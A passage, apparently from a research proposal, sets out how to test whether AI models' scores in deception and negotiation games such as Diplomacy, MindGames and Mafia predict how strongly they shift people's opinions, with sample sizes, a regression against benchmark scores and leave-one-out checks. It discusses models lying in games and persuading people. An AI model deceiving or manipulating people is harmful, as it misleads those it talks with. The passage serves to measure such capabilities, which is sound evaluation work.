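The political part is feasible. Suppose people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of about 20 points within each model's conversations, and the models' true effects have a standard deviation of about 2 points. With 400 conversations per model, the standard error of each estimated effect is 20/√400, or 1 point. By the formula above, true differences between the models would then account for 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance in their results. Testing twenty models would take 8,000 conversations, fewer than half as many as Hackenburg and colleagues collected.

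The games would be a bigger obstacle. At the pace of Cicero's league, 40 Diplomacy games for each of 20 models would take about three years, so only a few models could play Diplomacy. MindGames is quicker, but the researchers had to discard so many games that getting 100 usable ones per model could require starting nearly 300. Having 100 people talk with each model for a week would require 2,000 volunteers, so that part might have to be limited to a handful of models whose game scores differ widely.

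Game scores should also have to beat a cheaper forecast. If Yₘ is model m's effect outside the games, Gₘ its game score and Cₘ its score on general benchmarks, researchers could fit

Yₘ = α + βGₘ + γCₘ + εₘ

where εₘ is whatever the two scores fail to explain. If β is close to zero, the games add nothing to what an ordinary exam already reveals. To guard against a lucky fit, researchers should leave out one model at a time, predict its effect from the others, and check whether including the game score makes the errors smaller. They should also record refusals separately in both stages, since a model that refuses to lie in Mafia may have no objection to raising money for a charity.

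A later round should use models that did not exist during the first. Developers need forecasts about their next model, and a formula that fits this year's 20 models could fail if newer ones persuade differently. Researchers could keep the formula fixed, run each new model through the games on release, and publish its predicted effect before testing it on people outside the games.
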